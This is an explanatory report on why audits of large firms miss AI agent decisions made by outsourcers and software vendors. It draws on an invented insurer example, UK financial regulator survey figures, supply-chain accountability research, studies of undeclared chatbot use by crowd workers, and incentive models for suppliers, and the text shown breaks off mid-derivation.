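# Outsourcing and supplier chains as gaps in the audit of large firms' automation

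## What does an audit of a firm's automation cover when suppliers do the work?

An audit of a firm's automation examines the decisions that the firm has handed to software and the controls it keeps over them. An auditor independent of the work checks evidence against a stated standard. Suppliers complicate the audit. A large insurer may pay one company to handle claims and another for the software its own staff use. Both companies may run AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. A decision about a customer can then come from a system that the insurer does not own, has never tested and may not know exists.

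This matters for a simple argument about how to keep track of AI in the economy. The argument concerns delegation to AI, which means letting an AI system take or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise have made. It has two premises:

1. The delegation to AI that matters economically takes place in large organisations.
2. An inspector can find the delegation that takes place in a large organisation by examining that organisation.

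Conclusion: inspecting large organisations should be enough to track delegation to AI, or to limit it.

Premise 1 has some support. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, cite US Census Bureau figures showing that 42% of companies with 250 or more employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33% in January, compared with 22% of all US businesses. They add that large companies are practical to study because they publish a great deal and have reasons to disclose. But the figures only count companies that use AI and don't measure how many decisions each has delegated.

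Some narrower proposals rest on a similar idea. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI spreads through the economy, culture and politics, suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want the developers of the most capable models to report to government how far they have delegated their own research to AI agents. Neither proposal amounts to claiming that inspecting large firms would be enough. AI developers are also unusually easy to audit, since these agents work inside the company on its own projects. Insurers and banks are likely to be harder.

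The objection is that the two premises use the word "in" differently. Most delegation may well happen in large organisations if that includes everything anyone does on their behalf, but an inspector who examines the organisation sees only the work done inside it, and suppliers do part of the work elsewhere. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) make a version of this point in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They write that research on algorithmic accountability mostly takes the viewpoint of a single organisation, while several organisations linked by data flows now jointly produce what an AI system does. A reviewer of the paper for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, observes that most proposed rules assume one entity has the power to control the system.

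Their paper is conceptual and deals more with software services than with outsourced office work. They accept that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account. Their argument does not establish how much delegation happens at suppliers, which is an empirical question.

### The parties

An invented insurer makes the terms concrete. Four organisations stand behind each of its outsourced claims:

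- The insurer is the client, the organisation that buys a service or software and answers to its own customers and regulators for the result.
- The outsourcer runs the whole claims process for the insurer. It is one kind of supplier, a word that covers any outside firm that does work or provides software for the client. "Vendor" and "third party" mean the same thing.
- The claims-software vendor sells the outsourcer the program in which its agents work. For the insurer this company is a fourth party, a supplier's own supplier, with which the client usually has no contract.
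- The model provider runs the AI model on which the vendor's product depends.

The policyholder is at the far end of the chain and fits what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the recipient, someone who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it.

Companies in such a chain generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see. Our insurer knows its outsourcer and may know who the software vendor is, but it could easily be unaware of who provides the model.

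An audit also needs to define "delegation" carefully. With an AI agent, as Reed and colleagues describe it, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. The agent can use tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly, for instance by making a payment. When software only recommends an action, a person formally makes the decision. In practice, that person may start to approve every recommendation, and the auditor then has to judge whether, for example, a claims handler who does this is still making the decisions.

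Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between delegating execution, review and decision-making. They devised this division for AI research, but it is also useful here. In a claims department, an agent executes when it gathers the documents, reviews when it checks another agent's files, and decides when it accepts or refuses the claim. The figures below for the invented insurer include only claims that an agent decides.

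### What the auditor examines

According to ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, the international standard ISO 55001:2024 defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against set criteria. The definition covers internal audits, which an organisation conducts itself or has someone conduct on its behalf, and external audits, such as those by a client examining its supplier, a regulator or an outside accountant. It does not limit how far an audit can extend.

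*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the report of a University of Tokyo study group, distinguishes two things an auditor of AI might examine. The first is the AI system, which includes the trained model, the training data, the software and servers around it, and even the cameras that supply its data. The second is the organisation's internal controls, meaning its rules, approvals, test plans and staff training, and whether people follow them. The group warns that unless the parties agree beforehand which of these the auditor will examine, the result will disappoint some of them.

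An audit can find a firm's controls sound while revealing almost nothing about the system itself. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes an organisation that has carefully documented and audited its human approval hierarchy, but whose agents are configured by vendor defaults and the choices of individual engineers. Deploying AI has not reduced this organisation's exposure. Its auditor has examined which people may approve which decisions, but an agent running on a supplier's default settings may be making those decisions.

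Ema and colleagues say that if an outside vendor is the main party running the controls, and the client takes no part in them, the auditor should treat the vendor as a service organisation and include its controls in the audit. A proper audit of our insurer would then include the outsourcer, and premise 2 would hold if it were modified to require examining both the organisation and whoever runs controls for it.

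The study group is doubtful about the practice, though. Vendors subcontract to other vendors, contractual obligations make it hard to audit several companies at once, and it may be unclear who pays. Accountants partly address these problems with the SOC report, an independent report on one supplier's controls that many clients can share.

### Three channels

Contract staff are the channel closest to the firm's own operations. They work for a staffing firm or for themselves, usually under the client's direction and often on the client's systems. If a contract claims assessor uses an AI tool that the insurer has installed, an audit of the insurer's systems can detect it. But if she pastes the file into a chatbot on her own laptop and copies back the answer, the insurer's records show a human decision under her name.

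Software with AI built in is harder to classify, because the client runs it but the vendor controls much of what it does. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of exam-proctoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. A university that buys it depends on Amazon, even if its purchasing staff don't realize it. Providers also update their models and change their services after the sale, so the product a client vetted may be different a year later. An auditor who lists an insurer's programs will find the claims software, but may not learn from the list that the software has begun to decide claims.

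The third channel is an outsourcer that runs the whole process. The insurer sends out claims and gets back outcomes, while the working records stay on someone else's computers. The outsourcer also hires contract staff and buys its own software, so all three channels can operate again one step further from the client.

### What an audit of the insurer would find

Suppose the insurer receives 1,000,000 claims a year. All the figures here are invented.

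| Who handles the claims | Claims a year | Share that AI agents decide | Claims that AI agents decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 400,000 | 20% | 80,000 |
| Outsourcer | 600,000 | 70% | 420,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 |

An auditor who examines only the insurer's own systems can find at most 80,000 of the 500,000 agent decisions, or 16%. Anyone who assumed the in-house rate applied to all the insurer's claims would conclude that agents decide a fifth of them, when the true share is half.

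Two things produce the gap, and a little algebra separates them. Let *s* be the share of claims that the insurer handles itself, *a* the share of those that its agents decide, and *b* the share that the outsourcer's agents decide. The audit then captures

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

of all agent decisions. With *s* = 0.4, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, that is 0.08 / 0.50, or 16%. If the outsourcer automated at the insurer's own rate of 20%, the auditor would find 0.08 / 0.20, or 40%, which is simply the share of claims handled in-house. So outsourcing alone hides 60% of agent decisions in this example, and the outsourcer's heavier use of agents raises the hidden part to 84%. If outsourcers automated less than their clients, the audit would do better than 40%.

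The trend in in-house figures can mislead more than their level. Suppose the insurer moves another 100,000 claims to the outsourcer and both firms' automation rates stay the same. In-house agent decisions fall from 80,000 to 60,000, while the true total rises from 500,000 to 550,000. An inspector who checked only the insurer's own systems each year would record a decline in automation, and the insurer would find it easier to meet a legal cap on in-house agent decisions.

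An auditor can partly fix this with little effort by starting from the list of claims instead of the list of systems. She then learns that the insurer sent 600,000 claims elsewhere. She still does not know who or what decided them, but she knows how many she has not examined and will not mistake 80,000 for the total. A count of decisions also does not measure their stakes. The outsourced claims might all be for cracked windscreens, while the insurer's own staff handle the house fires.

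### How the other 420,000 decisions escape

Perhaps nobody at the insurer knows that the outsourcer uses AI agents. A contract can set a price per claim and a deadline without specifying who or what decides the claims. Outsiders will struggle to find this out from public sources. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They caution that such documents omit private deals. They began their search from 36 model providers, so coverage is densest around those companies. A contract between an insurer and its claims outsourcer could easily be missing.

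Clients' own publications are not much help either. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies did not publicly acknowledge a single AI risk. The researchers acknowledge that some of those companies may manage AI risks without disclosing them, but readers of company reports cannot tell whether they do.

Disclosure only partly solves the problem. If the outsourcer declares that agents decide 70% of the claims, the insurer may still have no way to check the figure or find out how the agents reach their decisions. Reed and colleagues point out that companies along the chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact.

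*Position is Power* (2025) studies system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a language model. Each organisation in the supplier chain can add its own instructions, often without the others seeing them. If the model starts to treat one group of people worse, an organisation cannot determine whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination.

Even if an auditor can check everything, there may be no one who answers for the result. Accountability, as Cobbe and colleagues use the word, requires someone to give an account and a forum that can impose consequences. An audit provides the account, but someone has to bear the consequences, and in a chain where typically no single company has overall control, each may say the next is responsible. The law has not settled who is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that a developer of AI agents has disclosed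 that it may face claims for harm its agents cause "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

The last difficulty, that nobody may answer for a decision, is easy to overstate. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, holding that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output bears regulatory responsibility for it. That case concerned an organisation's own use of a system, and a client whose outsourcer ran the agents could also blame the outsourcer. Even so, decisions that nobody answers for do little to hinder an inspector who only wants to count them, though they matter to one who wants to limit them. Undeclared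 and uncheckable use defeats both inspectors.

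## How much of large firms' AI comes from suppliers, and how well do firms know it?

Some of the most detailed figures on bought-in AI come from British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise the country's banks, insurers and investment firms, have surveyed firms about AI four times. They published the latest results on 26 October 2026 in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). They received 196 responses, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

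Suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems that these firms reported. Their share is higher, at 53%, among the systems that firms rate as high materiality, roughly the ones that matter most to the business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The table shows these results alongside those of earlier surveys, with adoption rates from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

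| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Suppliers' share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Suppliers' share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all systems | – | 16% | 7% |

In 2024, suppliers provided 35% of the systems that firms labelled high-materiality, almost the same as their share of all systems. Two years later they provided 53%, which was 14 points above their share of all systems. Firms now give the label to a smaller fraction of their systems, but the number of systems with the label still rose. Even if that number had stayed level, the number from suppliers would have grown by half (53/35), and the number built in-house would have fallen by more than a quarter (47/65).

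This trend is only a rough guide, because the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since the 2024 survey, which covered 118 firms according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The regulators themselves warn against direct comparison. The unit may also have changed, since the 2024 figures count "use cases" and the 2026 figures count "systems".

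A few firms could also have produced most of the rise. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the top ten respondents' share of high-materiality systems at 62%, or about six points each on average. If three typical firms in that group replaced their in-house systems with bought ones, or just reclassified them, the overall figure would rise by about 18 points, which is the entire increase since 2024.

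The 39% probably understates how much firms depend on suppliers. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, makes up 56% of reported systems. Since only 39% of systems are counted as supplied, at least 17% of all systems must be generative and counted as in-house. Few banks or insurers train their own large language models, so many of these "in-house" systems presumably run on another company's model. If a bank builds a complaints tool on such a model, the model provider can still change how the tool behaves.

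### What "knowing" a supplier's system means

Firms say they understand the AI they buy much less well than the AI they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of respondents rely on deep technical understanding for AI they develop internally, but 24% do for third-party AI. Legal 500 reports that 81% rely on vendor assurances and contract terms for highly material third-party systems.

If the 105 firms were a random sample, each of the first two percentages would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could not explain a gap of 53 points. But the survey was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a law firm's notice about it. Firms with orderly records may find such a questionnaire easier to complete, in which case the rest of the sector knows its suppliers' systems even less well. The bias could also run the other way, for instance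 if firms with only a few AI systems knew them thoroughly but didn't bother to answer.

The 24% and the 81% add up to more than 100%, so if both are percentages of the same group of firms, some firms chose both answers. A firm can rely on a vendor's assurances and also know the system well. For example, a bank might have its own engineers test a fraud model and still want the vendor's warranty.

The survey's figures are not enough to calculate the share of AI systems for which firms take a supplier's word. Suppliers provide 39% of systems and 81% of firms rely on vendor assurance, but multiplying these to get 32% would be wrong because the first is a share of systems and the second a share of respondents. If one firm buys 91 systems and has engineers who know them all in depth, while nine others buy one system each and trust the vendor, then nine firms in ten rely on assurance, but only for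 9 systems in 100. AI use among the respondents is also uneven. Almost half reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms reporting the most had 43% of the total. The true figure could be well below 32% if the heavy users know their suppliers' systems well, or above it if they don't.

A deeper objection is that technical understanding may be the wrong test. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three discussions the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought that the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs map to its outputs, would not last as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring of outcomes instead. On this view the 77% also looks doubtful, since a team can write all the code around a language model and still be unable to explain the model's answers.

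The objection has limited force for an audit of delegation. The insurer's auditor needs to know which claims the software decides, what instructions it follows, and how often a person overrules it. None of this requires seeing inside the model. A firm outside the 24% might have all of these facts, while a firm that understands the technology deeply might never have counted the decisions. The survey is therefore decent evidence that clients know less about suppliers' systems than about their own, but weak evidence about how many clients could tell an auditor what they have delegated.

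Wraight reports that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk principles (the rules by which a bank tests and approves the models it relies on) to vendors' models, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. But only 34% called limited transparency a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. If these survey percentages cover the same set of firms, at least 42% neither cite deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems nor consider limited transparency a major constraint. These firms may be right not to worry if the systems are simple, but vendors have little reason to disclose how their systems work to customers who will buy anyway.

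### Checks before and after launch

Of the firms that answered the full survey, 94% have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% have a central forum for governing AI or model risk. Human approval, review before deployment and due diligence on vendors are common. But controls are less common once a system is running. DIGIT reports that only around half of firms carry out ongoing monitoring, and that similar shares carry out periodic reviews and leakage tests, which check whether a system reveals data it should keep private.

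This matters more for bought systems than for those built in-house, because the vendor can change the product after the client has approved it. In February, members of the Bank's AI Consortium, a group in which regulators and practitioners discuss AI in finance, said that firms have limited control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They said firms also have limited visibility of update schedules and changes in performance. By June, members were also pointing out that the models within a single system can be updated independently of one another.

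Suppose our insurer tests its claims software in March, finds that it only drafts letters, and approves it. In July the vendor switches to a newer model and adds a feature that settles small claims. A firm that keeps monitoring the software has a fair chance of noticing the jump in automatic settlements. A firm that checks only before launch would have a file that is accurate only for the March version, and an auditor who relied on that file would miss the settlements.

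### How much the agents decide

Agents are already common among the firms that answered the full survey. DIGIT reports that 80% have deployed them and another 14% plan to within a year. It also gives the kinds of autonomy involved, and firms could evidently report more than one:

- 80% use agents to support decisions.
- 46% have agents that can carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions.
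- 2% have agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The survey's 46% figure is more relevant to an audit of delegation than the 2%, about two firms out of 105, that summaries tend to stress. An agent that pays every windscreen claim under £300 if the policy is valid and the photograph matches is acting within predefined rules. It has no broad autonomy, but no person decides those claims. A firm could truthfully tell the regulators that its agents are not broadly autonomous and still leave a great many decisions to them.

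Most rule-bound agents probably do less consequential work. The most widespread types help with coding and office productivity. 16% of respondents use agents to communicate automatically with customers, or 34% including planned deployments. The figure is at most 9% for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even including plans for the coming year. This is fairly good evidence that these firms currently hand few sensitive decisions to agents knowingly.

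Because of the word "knowingly", our invented insurer could fill in the regulators' questionnaire carefully and honestly and still leave out the 420,000 claims that its outsourcer's agents decide. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal commentary on guidance that the FCA published a week before the survey results, advises firms to map both the AI they use themselves and their exposure through service providers who may depend on AI tools.

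The figures for autonomous decision-making are also difficult to compare with 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 2% of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making and 55% had some degree of automated decision-making. The 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, not of use cases, so the two figures do not show that autonomy has stood still.

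### Do a few large firms hold most of it?

The survey gives some support to the claim that delegation is concentrated in large organisations. Ten respondents, or about 5% of the 196, hold 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones. If the same ten firms account for both shares, about 10% of their systems are high materiality, compared with under 5% of everyone else's. An inspector could reach well over half of the reported high-materiality systems by visiting only ten firms.

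Lewis Silkin takes this to suggest that the largest firms are moving fastest. That is plausible, but Wraight describes the ten as the firms reporting the most systems, which are not necessarily the largest. A company that keeps a thorough inventory, or lists every chatbot separately, would rank higher without having delegated anything more. One member of the AI Consortium observed in June that firms define AI use cases inconsistently. The number of systems also doesn't show how many decisions they make, since one credit-scoring model might decide on a million loans a year while twenty document-search tools make no decisions at all.

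Concentration also gives the inspector little idea of how much she would find inside the ten firms. They hold 62% of the high-materiality systems, and suppliers provide 53% of such systems across all respondents. The two groups must overlap by at least 15 points (62 + 53 − 100) and can overlap by at most 53, so suppliers could provide anywhere from 24% (15/62) to 85% (53/62) of the ten firms' high-materiality systems. If the share is near 24%, inspecting the firms' own technology would cover most of what matters, but if it is near 85%, the inspector would spend most of her time asking to see vendors' records.

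The suppliers are also concentrated, which might make them easier to oversee. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the relationships that firms reported with such providers, and the three largest sellers of access to models for 54%. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* gives the 2024 top-three shares as 73% for cloud and 44% for models. These figures cover the far end of the chain, but not the claims outsourcers and specialist software vendors in between, who may be much more numerous.

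### Evidence from outside the survey

Finance is heavily regulated, and its supervisors have long asked firms about models and outsourcing, so firms in other sectors may know less about what they buy. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for example to flag patients likely to deteriorate. Among those hospitals, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Only 61% had tested their models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The data predate the spread of AI agents, and doctors still decide what to do when a model flags a patient. But as in Britain, the software comes with a product the client already uses, and many clients never test it themselves.

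A worldwide survey of 300 banking leaders suggests that even a bank's own AI can be missing from its inventory. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 92% of respondents said that at least one large language model in their institution had been developed, or was operating, outside formal governance. Only 18% had fully operational governance processes embedded in the business. The research came from FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. SAS sells software for managing risk and AI models, so it has an interest in finding that banks govern them badly. A bank with one stray experiment would also count towards the 92% just as a bank with hundreds would. The survey result is compatible with the British finding that 94% of firms have an AI policy, because staff can ignore a policy or buy a tool that nobody checks against it.

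If bank staff run unregistered models, the British survey misses AI inside firms as well as at suppliers, so its total must be too low. It is harder to say whether suppliers' 39% share is also too low, because that depends on whether firms overlook suppliers' AI more often than their own. An outsourcer's agents seem easier to overlook than a colleague's, but nobody has shown this with figures on both from the same firms.

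Public records let researchers study the AI supply chain without relying on clients' answers. Cen and colleagues mapped it with an automated pipeline. For each model provider on their starting list, the software runs Google searches month by month from November 2022 onwards and collects the text of the pages it finds, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model then identifies relationships between organisations and classifies them by type, such as supply, investment, ownership and partnership. Supply links run from supplier to user, so a reader can trace a product back towards its source.

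An auditor could search the public dataset for the insurer's claims-software vendor, find a press release about the vendor's deal with a model provider, and so identify a fourth party that the insurer had never heard of. Each entry links to its source document, so she can check that the language model read it correctly.

The network of announced deals cannot be used to work out how much of a firm's AI comes from suppliers, because companies seldom issue a press release about software they wrote themselves. Much of the network also rests on little evidence. Only about 4,500 of its roughly 9,700 organisations appear in three or more rows of the data, and the rest are known from one or two mentions. Cen and colleagues caution that press releases may play up good news and gloss over risks. Outsourcers sit between the model providers at the centre of the network and the clients who answered the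 British survey, and neither source covers them well.

### AI use that nobody declares

All of the British figures depend on somebody at the firm knowing about the AI. To measure undeclared use, researchers have to examine the work itself. The best-known attempts concern crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fee. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. Workers had done the same task before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers had summaries that people had certainly written. They trained a classifier to tell such summaries from machine-written ones, and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers typed or pasted their text. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

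That estimate rests on only 46 summaries, and summarising is a task especially well suited to chatbots. The researchers did not claim that the estimate held for other kinds of work. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), put the rate at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Self-reports give a similar figure for a different task. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that about a third of participants on Prolific, another online platform, admitted using language models to help answer open-ended questions.

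Applying these rates to an outsourcer's claims handlers would be rash. Crowd workers are anonymous, earn money by the task and use their own computers, while a claims handler usually has a supervisor and may work on a locked-down machine. However, the studies used models that are now several generations old, and an outsourcer paid a fixed price per claim has the same reason to save time as a worker paid a fixed price per summary. A freelance assessor working from home on her own laptop is probably the closest match to the crowd workers.

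The follow-up also tested remedies that a client might try. Some workers were asked not to use language models, and others were hindered from using them, for instance by disabling copy and paste. These measures cut the estimated rate of use by about half. A ban in a supplier's contract might similarly reduce undeclared use without ending it. However, workers who had been asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords, so a client that judges contractors only on output quality could end up rewarding those who ignore a ban.

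## Why can a client not see what its suppliers' AI agents do?

Secret chatbot use by a supplier's staff is only part of what a client misses. An outsourcer's managers can decide to hand an insurer's claims to AI agents, train people to supervise them and report the project to their own board, and the insurer may still hear nothing about it, even if nobody lies. This can happen for at least five reasons, most of them ordinary features of how companies buy services and software.

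### Five routes out of sight

Under many contracts, the client pays for results. If the insurer pays a fixed price for every claim settled within ten days, the outsourcer reports how many claims it settled and how fast, but has no duty to report how it settled them. Aneja and Coronado's *Multidimensional sourcing* (2024) reports that 67% of respondents to a Deloitte outsourcing survey were adopting outcome-based relationships with suppliers. *AI-Enabled Outsourcing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes prices moving away from labour and towards business value. How much the client learns about the agents depends partly on which results the contract measures. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) suggests several measures, including the share of invoices that agents process correctly and the share of their autonomous actions that lead to complaints.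 To calculate the complaints figure, a supplier has to count the autonomous actions, and an auditor of delegation wants that count but can't get it from accuracy and speed figures alone.

Agents can also replace staff inside a service that otherwise stays the same. For example, a contract may describe a team of claims handlers, and the price and monthly report may not change as agents take over one task after another. HFS Research, which surveyed more than 300 executives of very large companies with the consultancy EY, observes that clients still buy work at a price set for eight consultants when a model now does most of it overnight. The survey found that 81% of these companies would consider proposals for AI-led services, but it doesn't measure replacement that clients don't know about, since a company considering such a proposal knows what it is buying. Deloitte's *Global outsourcing survey*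 (Aneja, Coronado and Stoler, 2024) comes a little closer. It reports that 83% of executives used AI as part of outsourced services and 20% were developing strategies to manage these "digital workers". At least 63% therefore used AI in this way without developing a strategy to manage it, although the figures are two years old and include simple automation bots.

SCL's *Outsourcing Contracts and AI* (2026), written by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, points out that a client can often supervise the supplier's employees or have one of them removed. These traditional rights are little help once AI agents do the team's work. For example, if an agent decides claims, removing a claims handler doesn't change how it decides them.

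Software that the client has already approved may gain AI in an update, as when the insurer's letter-drafting program began to settle small claims. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) lists other such changes, including wider access to customer information, and warns that existing contracts may not require the vendor to give adequate notice. The insurer is worse off when the outsourcer holds the software licence, because the vendor then sends its release notes to the outsourcer and the insurer has never approved the program.

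Sometimes the model changes while the software that uses it stays the same. A commentary on contracts for AI agents, published by Mondaq, gives the example of an agent that handles customers' complaints from start to finish and can pay compensation without asking anyone. If the model provider retunes the model, the service stays up, but the agent may start to judge complaints differently. The supplier can also pass work on to another company, or to that company's agents. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes agents that start further agents, and predicts that the chain will therefore grow faster than any one company can trace it.

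The last route runs through the client's own systems. The insurer issues logins to the outsourcer's staff, and the outsourcer lets an agent use one. The insurer has its best chance of noticing an agent here, because its own computers record the activity. If one account closes 1,200 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 seconds, the user is probably not a person. The insurer could also learn about the agent from its software vendor. SCL notes that vendors often charge per human user, and that an AI system doing the work of many people may exceed the volume the licence allows. But an agent that spreads its work over 40 accounts at a human pace would look like 40 claims handlers. Giving each agent its own login, one of the safeguards in the Mondaq commentary, would solve this if the outsourcer complied.

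### Who holds which record

To establish whether an agent decided a claim, an auditor would want four records. The first is the action log, which lists what the system did and when. The second is the instructions and settings, including the prompts, the payment limits and the rules for sending a claim to a person. The third is the version of the model, and the fourth is a record of which people reviewed the decision and what information they had. The table shows where these records would probably be in the invented insurer's chain, assuming the vendor hosts the claims program and sends requests to the model provider over the internet.

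| | Action log | Instructions and settings | Model version | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Outcomes, and activity in its own systems | Its claims rules and the contract | Only what others tell it | Reviews by its own staff |
| Outsourcer | Case files, and which claims went to agents | Its own prompts, payment limits and routing rules | What the vendor announces | Names of the staff who approved claims |
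| Claims-software vendor | Each step the agent took in the program | Its own prompts and default settings | The version it ordered | The time of each click |
| Model provider | Requests and answers, while it keeps them | Its own standing instructions and safety settings | The version that ran | None |

The vendor has the most detailed action log, but the insurer has no contract with the vendor. *Position is Power* found that each company sees only the prompts it wrote, so instructions are the most scattered record. Suppose an agent refuses a claim for a stolen bicycle. The outsourcer instructed it to settle theft claims under £500, while the vendor's default setting is to reject claims without a receipt. Neither company can explain the refusal from its own records.

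Even the vendor may be wrong about which model it is using. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports an audit by Gao and colleagues of nine companies that ran Meta's openly available Llama models for customers in mid-2024. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave outputs whose statistical pattern differed from the original model's. The difference need not be dishonest, since a company might compress a model to run it more cheaply and think the result equivalent. The sample is small and old, but customers would find it hard to repeat the audit. Tests based on outputs need many queries, and tests based on the model's internal probabilities can wrongly indicate a different model because of small numerical variations.

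The human review record is probably the easiest to misread. A claims program can log that a handler clicked "approve" on 300 files in an hour. An auditor would learn more from the timestamps than from the approvals, because they show that the handler approved a file every 12 seconds. But the outsourcer, which presents the evidence of human control, has the handlers' names, and the timestamps are held by the vendor.

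### The accountability horizon

To collect these records, the insurer would have to ask everyone in the chain, and it may not know who they all are. Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a firm cannot see the rest of its supply chain. They generally put it at one or two steps along the chain, and the model provider is three steps from our insurer.

A provider of AI services may not know what its customers' applications do either, as Cobbe and colleagues point out. A provider that doesn't know its model refuses burglary claims can't warn anyone that a new version will refuse more of them. To assess the risk, someone has to know both how one company built the model and how another uses it, and often nobody does. The same problem arises with hiring software. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*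 (2026) describes systems assembled from different vendors' résumé parsers, ranking algorithms and scoring models, each controlled by a company with its own obligations.

The chain can also change from one claim to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a video service that sends an image to a separate company's facial recognition system only after detecting a face. A claims program might send a photograph to an image-analysis firm only when the damage exceeds £2,000. The insurer could hold an accurate list of suppliers and still not know which of them contributed to a particular decision. An auditor would do better to pick finished claims and trace each one back to the suppliers involved.

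News of a model change passes from the provider to the vendor, then to the outsourcer, and then to the insurer. If each company passes on 80% of the relevant changes it knows about, and the omissions are independent, the vendor hears of 80% of the provider's relevant changes, the outsourcer 64% and the insurer 51%. Real omissions are unlikely to be independent, because a change that looks trivial to one company will often look trivial to the next. Greater willingness to share information would help only so far, because, as Reed and colleagues note, a supplier may not realise it has created a risk.

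How far clients can see along their supply chains is an open question. Cobbe and colleagues illustrate the accountability horizon with examples but did not measure it. Cen and colleagues, who built the public map of AI suppliers, describe the evidence on relationships between organisations as relatively underdeveloped. A large insurer with a strong purchasing department may see three steps along the chain, while a small one sees one.

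### Why a supplier might not tell

The companies that do know have reasons to keep quiet. Economists call the problem hidden action, or moral hazard: a buyer pays for work without seeing how the seller does it, and the seller chooses the method that suits the seller. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1979 paper by the economist Bengt Holmström for the idea and applies it to companies that sell access to AI models. (Textbooks call the seller "the agent", which would be confusing here.)

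Suppose the insurer pays the outsourcer £12 a claim. A human handler costs the outsourcer £9 a claim and an AI agent costs £1, so switching raises its profit from £3 to £11 a claim. If the insurer found out, it would ask for a lower price. The outsourcer therefore has a reason to stay silent even if its agents do better work than its staff, so silence alone is poor evidence that the work is bad.

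Penalties for mistakes may not change the outsourcer's choice. Say the insurer checks 5% of claims and charges £100 for each error it finds. Even if the agents got every claim wrong and the staff got none wrong, the penalties would average £5 a claim, less than the £8 saved. Only the fear of losing the contract would stop the outsourcer. It would surely fear that in this extreme case, but if the error rate rose by only a few points, it might reasonably expect to keep the contract.

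Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out what happens when the seller's pay does depend on quality. The seller secretly chooses a language model and how much text, measured in units called tokens, the model processes while working on the task. Quality rises with the number of tokens *x* and then levels off:

*q* = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the best quality the model can reach and *k* is how quickly it gets there. The buyer sees only *q* and gives the seller a share *α* of its value, while the seller pays *c* per token and so earns *αq* − *cx*. A model is worth running only if *α* exceeds *τ* = *c*/(*Mk*). When the seller uses the most profitable number of tokens, its profit is

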